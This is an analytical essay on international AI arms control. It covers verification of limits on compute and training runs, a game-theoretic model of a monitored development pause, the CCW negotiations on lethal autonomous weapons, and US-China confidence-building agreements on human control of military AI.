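The most famous dispute about how much inspection is enough concerned nuclear tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 first pushed American and Soviet leaders to pursue serious nuclear arms control, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, published by the American Foreign Service Association. The leaders wanted to ban all tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and each visit would also be an opportunity to spy.

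By early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, down from as many as 20. Khrushchev believed American officials had told Soviet officials that about three would be enough, which the Americans denied. That April he complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three and Washington had then made him look foolish. By the summer he had withdrawn the offer.

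A rough calculation shows how little separated the two numbers. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would give them a 20 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 42 percent chance. A 90 percent chance would take 26 visits. Good intelligence would improve all these odds. Seismology could help estimate them, but governments still had to judge what chance was good enough.

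How much verification is enough depends on what a violator would gain, how much harm a few secret tests would do, and how much spying the host will tolerate. Politicians also have reasons to change the standard. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test-ban negotiations, describes the argument over whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to build and what would happen to a government that was caught.

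In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests, which they continued for decades. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, so dropping the disputed part was better than having no agreement, but it did not stop the development of new warheads.

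Daley expects AI to make such disputes worse. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI adds to the problem because software that finds violations in the data can also find secrets there, including in records inspectors collected years earlier. To verify a cap on training, the parties would have to agree on how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability.

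### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause in developing the most capable AI. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research.

Each country scores 1.0 if both race and 2.5 if both pause. The pause is better because the chance of a catastrophe falls from 40 to 10 percent and neither country pays for a race. Each therefore gains 1.5, and this is the most it will spend on monitoring. A country that secretly resumes development scores 3.2 if it gets away with it. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes too, and both are back at 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection in time reaches 32 percent, because

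0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

The time monitors have to detect cheating depends on how long the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause, this is 12 months. It is longer than the six-month lag because the follower has relied mostly on the leader's ideas, and there are fewer left to take as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later can therefore catch up faster, even though neither country's models have improved. Monitors must then detect the cheating sooner, which costs more.

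| Month of the pause | Time to respond (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter the other.

Gan then changes one term at a time. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and monitors can verify this, the pause becomes safer and worth more to both, and it holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much but the safety term is absent, the pause holds until month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because the remaining 4.2 months of the pause are too short for a cheat to catch up before development resumes. The model therefore does not predict that the agreement collapses then.

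These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the scores and the monitoring cost to illustrate the argument, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause fails on the first day. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for the pause to work at the original monitoring cost.

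The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that catching up with the leader is decisive in itself. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each country must also believe that the other would resume if it discovered a violation. With the much higher catastrophe risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to resume is not credible. Safety research gradually makes the race less dangerous, and the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even when a pause is possible in the model, the countries may still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

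A government might also want more than a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. If each country spent its whole gain on monitoring, the chance of catching one on the first day would be about 49 percent, or 74 percent if monitoring cost half as much. A legislature that insisted on 90 percent would reject both figures, although either would deter cheating. Even if everyone accepted the model, the dispute over whether to require three or seven inspections could recur.

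Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, which are central to Coe and Vaynman's argument. If lost secrets raised the cost by three-quarters, the pause would fail on the first day. But the time to respond shrinks only because chips accumulate. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep it from shrinking, but would restrict civilian computing much more.

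### The case against any agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States should refuse such agreements and deny China as much AI capability as possible. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies.

They argue that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They are right about models in use, but they also consider computing time and electricity impossible to inspect or cap, which their own policy contradicts. They want strict export controls on chips, including chips already sold, and officials cannot enforce those controls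 without finding out who has the chips.

Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. These leaks are a fair warning to anyone planning an international register, and they are also a problem for export controls, which don't need the buyer's government to cooperate.

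Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger argument about who gains from a slowdown. China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else while it speeds up would help it. If both sides really stop, the gap stays the same, but in Gan's model the follower still gains something because it could close the gap faster later. The leader may also be giving up an advantage that would have become permanent. Daley accepts that a country expecting such an advantage would have no reason even to exchange warnings about training runs. The possible loss of a lead justifies demanding terms that protect it, such as a freeze on new chips, but it justifies refusing every agreement only if the lead is worth more than the reduction in risk, which Dodge and Hochberg do not try to show.

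Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record during the Cold War. By their own account, the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act, so better inspection would not have helped. The Soviet Union's huge secret germ-weapons programme broke a treaty that had no inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy more than 1,800 missiles. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008. These few cases cannot prove that inspections prevent cheating, but they give no reason to do without inspections. Dodge and Hochberg are right that detection achieves little unless governments are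 ready to respond.

Their alternative has a time limit too. They cite estimates that the West's control of key chip technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could achieve the longer figure. That could be long enough to win a race, if winning would bring a lasting advantage. If not, the United States would be seeking an agreement later with less to offer.

### Showing compliance and little else

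Governments can reduce what inspectors learn by managing their access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors into only some rooms, chosen at random, but it must try to answer their concerns in another way. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips with the screens off, but they would still learn the number of chips and their layout.

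Some checks can show whether a state is complying without revealing anything else. The INF talks succeeded after American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections at any time and place and instead proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted ones worked. Coe and Vaynman report that both governments then judged the risk to their secrets to be mild, although they knew that some violations might go undetected.

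A power meter outside a military computing site could do a similar job. A site of H100 chips that never draws more than 3 megawatts would need at least about two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, whatever it is computing. The parties could leave such sites uninspected if they also limited their number, since a country might otherwise split a forbidden run among them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest running military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, which would also leave fewer military secrets in the civilian data centres that are open to inspectors.

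Even simple answers can reveal sensitive information if inspectors ask often enough. Weekly reports from 100 data centres would produce 5,200 answers a year, and an analyst could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory is preparing a new model. Daley therefore wants the inspected country to be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

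An international agency could do the monitoring and tell the parties only whether each was complying. Both parties would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies. After what happened in Iraq, a government has reason to doubt that it would keep spies out.

Equipment that both sides build could reduce the need for trust. The host fears that an inspector's device will collect its secrets, while the inspector fears that the host's device will give false readings. If they design it together and make several copies, the inspector can choose one at random to install and both sides can take another apart. In 2007 Britain, a nuclear power, began working with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on methods for checking warheads. Their work included a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only whether the reading matches what the owner declared. An AI version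 would be harder to build, because engineers would have to examine chips with billions of transistors for hidden changes.

Governments can start testing verification methods before they agree on a limit. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used the results in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable and proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first, in which engineers from both sides measure what each device detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

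## Talks where one state can block: autonomous weapons

Better ways to verify a limit help only if governments are willing to agree on one. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

### The least willing state sets the ceiling

Suppose five states rate possible rules from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and each has a strictest rule it would accept.

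| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest acceptable rule | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Three of the five states could adopt a rule with a strictness of 6 by simple majority. If adoption required four votes, the strictest rule that could pass would be a 3. Under consensus it would be a 1, however much the other four wanted a stricter rule.

E loses very little by refusing. When it objects, the usual result is another round of talks, and E keeps building weapons in the meantime. E's objections also help D, which would reject a rule of 6 too. While E objects, D can keep quiet or offer to mediate, and the others never find out D's own limit.

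E's position is weaker if A, B and C might write their own treaty. Say E would lose 2 points from that treaty, through damage to its reputation and lost arms sales, even if it stayed out. Say it would also lose one point for each point of strictness above 1 in a common rule. E would then accept a common rule of up to 3 to keep A, B and C from leaving. D would accept 3 as well, so the ceiling rises from 1 to 3. But this requires E to believe that A, B and C would leave, and those three to prefer a rule of 3 that binds all five parties to a rule of 6 that binds only themselves.

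### From discussion to a text

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014, and a group of governmental experts first met in 2017. At the CCW's 2021 Review Conference, the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the countries that opposed any binding restriction, according to Fortune (2021). The members settled for more talks, under a mandate that Human Rights Watch (2021) called vague. Members have since asked for more than that mandate provided.

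| Year agreed | Task of the expert group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures | 10 days in 2022 |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving its legal nature open | 30 days, 2024 to 2026 |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form | 2027 and 2028 |

WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. By September it was 76. Seventy of those were CCW members, which is a majority of the membership, but a single state could still block them.

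On the night of 4 September the group adopted its text by consensus. The text includes the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon that all the members accept. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that evening that the test is whether a system can identify, select and engage targets without intervention, not what its makers designed it for. A drone that looks for any tank in a valley is covered because it chooses within a class of targets, but one sent against a particular column that officers have already picked out may not be.

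Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts that the Russian, American and other delegations insisted on before they would agree to the text. The cuts removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to the laws of war. Human Rights Watch still considers the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

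### Five days in November

Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating a treaty. They wanted it finished within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises The Guardian's reporting. The United States wanted five years, while France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

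Russia's first objection was to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, and members had to continue in informal meetings, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. A year earlier, Australia had submitted a *Working paper* (2025) for itself and 49 other states protesting against attempts to keep observers out. At a preparatory meeting in September, a Russian delegate complained that observers had made "politicized" accusations against members in 2022 and 2023, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) shows. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so its objection probably had as much to do with avoiding criticism as with weapons.

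On the Thursday the Russians demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages that did not concern autonomous weapons. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was stalling in bad faith and that the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans were in D's position, since Russia's objections meant they never had to show whether they would have signed anything stronger.

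The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, following hours of argument over a few words. One diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, according to the Greek site Infocom. The expert group will spend two years developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it should recommend whether to make the instrument a binding protocol to the CCW. The procedural quarrels left the review conference no time to review the convention.

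Supporters of a treaty thus gave up their one-year deadline and any commitment to binding rules. In return, the objectors accepted that the group would write an instrument and not just list elements of one, and the United States settled for two years instead of five. The new mandate is largely about what the United States had asked for in September, which was further work on how existing law applies to these weapons.

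Support is much broader outside the CCW. In October the United Nations General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate an instrument. The Red Cross (ICRC) counts 163 states in support, according to Anews. The committee's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, passed by 164 votes to 5, with Russia and India against and China and Israel abstaining, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That resolution mainly requested a report, so support has held almost steady even though the request has become far more demanding.

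The 163 governments that voted for "an instrument" may not all want a treaty, since an instrument need not be binding. During the Geneva conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 countries in favour of a treaty.

### What each objector refuses

Russia comes closest to refusing any new law. Its delegate said at the September preparatory meeting there were no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how, so Russia can endorse human control without changing anything its army does.

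Turkey objects to making the rules binding. Before it joined the consensus in September, its delegate said for the record that the group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument. She added that Turkey did not accept the text as evidence of customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. A CCW protocol binds only the members that join it, so an objector could let the others write one and stay out. But Turkey seems to worry that rules it has not signed could still come to bind it, which helps explain why a government would block a treaty at all. At the preparatory meeting the following week, India warned against stigmatising new technologies.

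The American position is less absolute than either. The United States praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and asked for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its delegate spoke of developing "an instrument", though the United States opposes a binding one.

Israeli delegates argued at earlier sessions that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons might help armies to obey it. In December 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States were among the five states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which passed with 167 in favour. The resolution committed governments to little more than informal, non-binding exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

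Definitions used to be a separate obstacle. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while others replied that the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality. The September text has eased this dispute but does not settle what a treaty should ban. China said in 2023 that it would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once states agreed on a definition. But in a 2022 working paper it had described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban without giving anything up.

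The September cuts suggest that some delegations want to keep their own weapons free of limits, though none says so. A government that objected only to legally binding rules would have little reason to cut "predictability" and "reliability" from a text without legal force, though it might have expected others to turn the text into a treaty later. In either case, the objection extends to the content of the rules, and a promise to keep them voluntary would not remove it.

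### The objectors' reasons

The most common objection to new rules is that the laws of war already apply. These require a commander to judge, for example, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC replies in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what they will hit, or when and where. It is hard to see how a commander could weigh the harm from an attack without knowing its target or location. Objectors could answer that the existing rules already forbid such an attack, and that an army that ignores them would ignore a new rule too. That is a fair point about armies acting in bad faith, but armies that mean to comply would still benefit from knowing what control their allies and rivals consider sufficient.

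Russia also says that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. If they can, that is a reason to permit accurate weapons, which a rule requiring predictable effects would allow. Brazil complained that the September text did not even recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

India wants more time because the technology is changing fast, and Singapore warned in September that a premature treaty without the states that make these weapons would hardly be effective. Brazil replied in November that armies are already using these weapons. CCW members have also acted early before. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them on a large scale, and both Russia and the United States later joined it. But blinding lasers had little military value, and autonomy has much more.

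### The view that machines must never decide to kill

For governments and campaigners on the other side, accuracy is not the main issue. Egypt's representative told the First Committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. People who hold this view usually argue that a machine treats its victims as objects because it cannot understand what it means to end a life, and that nobody can properly answer for its choice.

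Critics reply that soldiers already kill people in war without considering the individual victim. An artillery crew shells a map reference, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If machines eventually made fewer mistakes than tired soldiers, a ban would also lead to more civilian deaths. Defenders of the principle can answer that the artillery crew at least chose the place and the moment, and that most governments have banned anti-personnel mines. But they still face a tragic trade-off over accuracy. They must either drop their rule once machines become reliable, which is when armies will most want to use them, or keep it and accept the deaths of some civilians whom the machines would have spared.

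Their proposals are less absolute than "never". Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. The ICRC (2026) would ban weapons aimed directly at people and restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. A ship's computer could still shoot down incoming missiles. But a tank is also military by nature, and a machine that selects it as a target in effect decides to kill the crew inside. Both proposals therefore include an exception to the principle, and states could negotiate how broad it should be.

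### Treaties without the refusers

Campaigners have got around the CCW's veto before. In May 1996 its members restricted landmines further but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban in Ottawa by the end of the following year. Negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not.

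Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, though the United States had already halted its exports in 1992, before the treaty. For many years the United States also hardly used the mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. These gains have proved fragile. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and the United States agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

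A second ban started with a proposal much like the one in November. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* records that in 2006 Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and the Holy See asked the CCW for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. Four of the six were among the seven proposers of 2026. The CCW did not agree, so Norway began separate talks, and 107 states met in Dublin in 2008 to conclude a treaty. France, Germany and Japan took part, according to Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), and Britain agreed during the conference to give up its own stocks. France, Germany, Japan and Britain now prefer voluntary rules or a mixture on autonomous weapons, but given what they did on cluster munitions, they may change their position.

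The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had much less effect on outsiders. At a General Assembly conference, 122 states voted for it, and more than 70 have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has given up a warhead because of it. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in makers of nuclear weapons.

Neither the landmine ban nor the nuclear ban relies on strong verification. Members of the landmine ban report every year on their stocks and minefields. They can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote but never have, and campaigners do most of the monitoring. Under the nuclear ban, members without nuclear weapons keep their existing safeguards agreements with the IAEA. If a nuclear-armed state joined, an international authority would verify that it disarmed, but the negotiators put off choosing that authority.

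### Whether to leave the CCW

The first argument for leaving the CCW is that any state can veto a decision there, whereas no state has a veto in the General Assembly. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch also points out that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Stop Killer Robots argued in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that objectors favour long mandates because these hold back work elsewhere. The new mandate could hold back that work until 2028.

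But diplomats warned in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) that a ban would be of little use if only states without autonomous weapons joined it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but told the September meeting that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. The current talks have also produced the September description of autonomous weapons. A treaty written elsewhere could borrow that description, and Washington and Moscow would find it harder to dismiss because they agreed to it.

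The landmine precedent may not carry over well to autonomous weapons. A mine injury proves that somebody laid a mine, so campaigners could shame even governments that had signed no treaty. After a drone strike, outsiders can rarely tell who or what chose the target. Major armies also expect far more from autonomy than they did from mines. For both reasons, Russia, Israel and the United States would probably ignore a separate treaty, much as the nuclear powers have ignored the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Middle-sized arms producers might not ignore it, if the cluster munitions talks are a guide.

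The possibility of leaving the CCW could still help the states that stay, since it would give other states more to lose by refusing. So far, those that stay have done little to make leaving credible. Nearly every delegation that addressed the question in September called the CCW the right place for the talks. Panama, an exception, proposed cutting any repeat of the old mandate to five days of meetings and exploring Article 8 of the convention. Under that article, a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol, and 70 of the 128 are ready to negotiate one. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the original convention.

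States that face one of the refusers in war would find a separate treaty hardest to join. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol in November, according to LB.ua. A protocol negotiated in the CCW might one day bind Russia too, whereas a treaty without Russia would restrict Ukraine's drones but not Russia's. Russia's neighbours have just left the landmine ban because it bound them and not Russia.

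## Agreements without inspection: the United States, China and recent declarations

In November 2026, while delegates in Geneva argued over the wording of a text on autonomous weapons, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. By the American account, they agreed on 19 November that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

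A verified limit forbids something and gives the other parties a way to check compliance. An example would be a cap on training runs, checked with power meters at the data centres. A confidence-building measure forbids no capability and needs no inspectors. If two governments agree to phone each other when an AI system malfunctions, each keeps every model and weapon it has, so even a government that refuses to trade away its AI capabilities can accept such an agreement. The Shenzhen understanding falls between the two. It is worded like a limit on use, but without verification it can do little more than signal each side's intentions.

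Such measures help most when both sides want to avoid the same event. Lonergan, who argues for them in War on the Rocks (2026), gives an example from the spring of 2026. During the American operation against Iran, a bogus intelligence report written by AI brought Washington and Beijing close to war. Neither government wanted war, and both would have benefited from a quick way to check the report.

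### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led by diplomats and security officials. According to the Chinese readout in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its industry. It still holds both positions.

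That November, Xi met President Joe Biden in Peru, and they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI, according to the White House statement quoted in the Slovak newspaper Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. They gave up little by making the nuclear commitment, since few leaders want a machine to decide on nuclear war for them.

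After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of AI talks but gave few details (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The talks began in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

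Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each side's official summary. For the Shenzhen meeting, the American account comes from a television interview with Bessent, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account comes from the state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

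| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| September: next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | No "major military operation" without a human | AI "remains under human control" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, but elsewhere the term usually means AI far more capable than people. An American official could therefore later argue that a faulty targeting program was not an "SI incident". The difference in dates matters less, though a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

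The November versions differ more. In the Chinese one, Xi proposes to Trump that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control, but does not mention armies. China's foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems either, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Beijing could therefore deny making the promise Bessent described without contradicting anything it has published.

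### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), still described the meeting as upcoming and suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

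By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had happened or what it produced. They may count the summit as the November exchange, in which case the known result on AI is the understanding about human involvement. They may instead have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

Public plans for the incident channel are also incomplete. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models, but as of 17 November nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

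### What "involving a human" leaves open

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in one interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically, while the third would let software choose every target once a president had ordered the operation to begin.

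Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has defined a major military action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation at once. An army that attacked 1,000 targets in a day could say that a human was involved in either case. One officer confirming each strike would have about 86 seconds per target, even working all 24 hours, while a general could approve the full list in the morning and leave the strikes to the machine.

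Neither government has named a consequence for a breach. A state could respond to a violation by complaining or withdrawing its own promise, but it would first have to detect the violation, which is rarely possible from outside.

The choice of negotiators adds to the doubt, because the finance and trade officials who lead the dialogue do not command the forces concerned. Chinese naval officers did meet American commanders in Shanghai in the week of the summit to discuss preventing accidents between ships and aircraft, according to UA.News' *USA i Chiny uzgodniły program morskich grup roboczych na 2027 rok*. Until officers like these discuss what human involvement requires, the understanding is unlikely to change how either military operates.

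The two governments could reach the understanding because it did not cover their competition over AI, American rules on chips and computing power, or global regulation. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US government had tightened the rules on chips and on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 1 December China's commerce ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. In Shenzhen, where he was attending a meeting of Pacific leaders, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

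### The Cold War case for talking

Lonergan accepts that these measures are not arms control. They would not slow either country's research or alter the balance of power, and nobody would enforce them. Lonergan prefers them because arms control looks unachievable when the great powers have little interest in new treaties and neither country knows how much military advantage it would lose by limiting AI.

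The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 they set up a hotline, which Washington used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 they added permanent centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the American and Russian governments extended these to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

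This record shows that hostile governments will build and use such channels. It is weaker evidence that the channels prevented wars, since the superpowers had other strong reasons not to fight. In 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert despite the hotline. Lonergan also concedes that confidence-building talks can become an end in themselves and that governments can easily abandon what they agree to.

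China and the United States have a worse record. They signed an agreement on maritime safety talks in 1998, but the meetings stopped for 20 months from August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about it. China seems to withhold contact when relations are bad, which is when contact matters most.

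### Red lines, a definition and a hotline

The most detailed proposals come from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each set out what their governments could agree on. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the main points.

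Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Both proposals limit how AI is used, so under Sisson's rule each government could still keep the software for such an attack and order its use.

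Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. This would address the main gap in the Shenzhen understanding. A precise definition would also be harder to agree on than the phrase alone, because one army's existing systems might turn out to violate it.

Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first government could say that the response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

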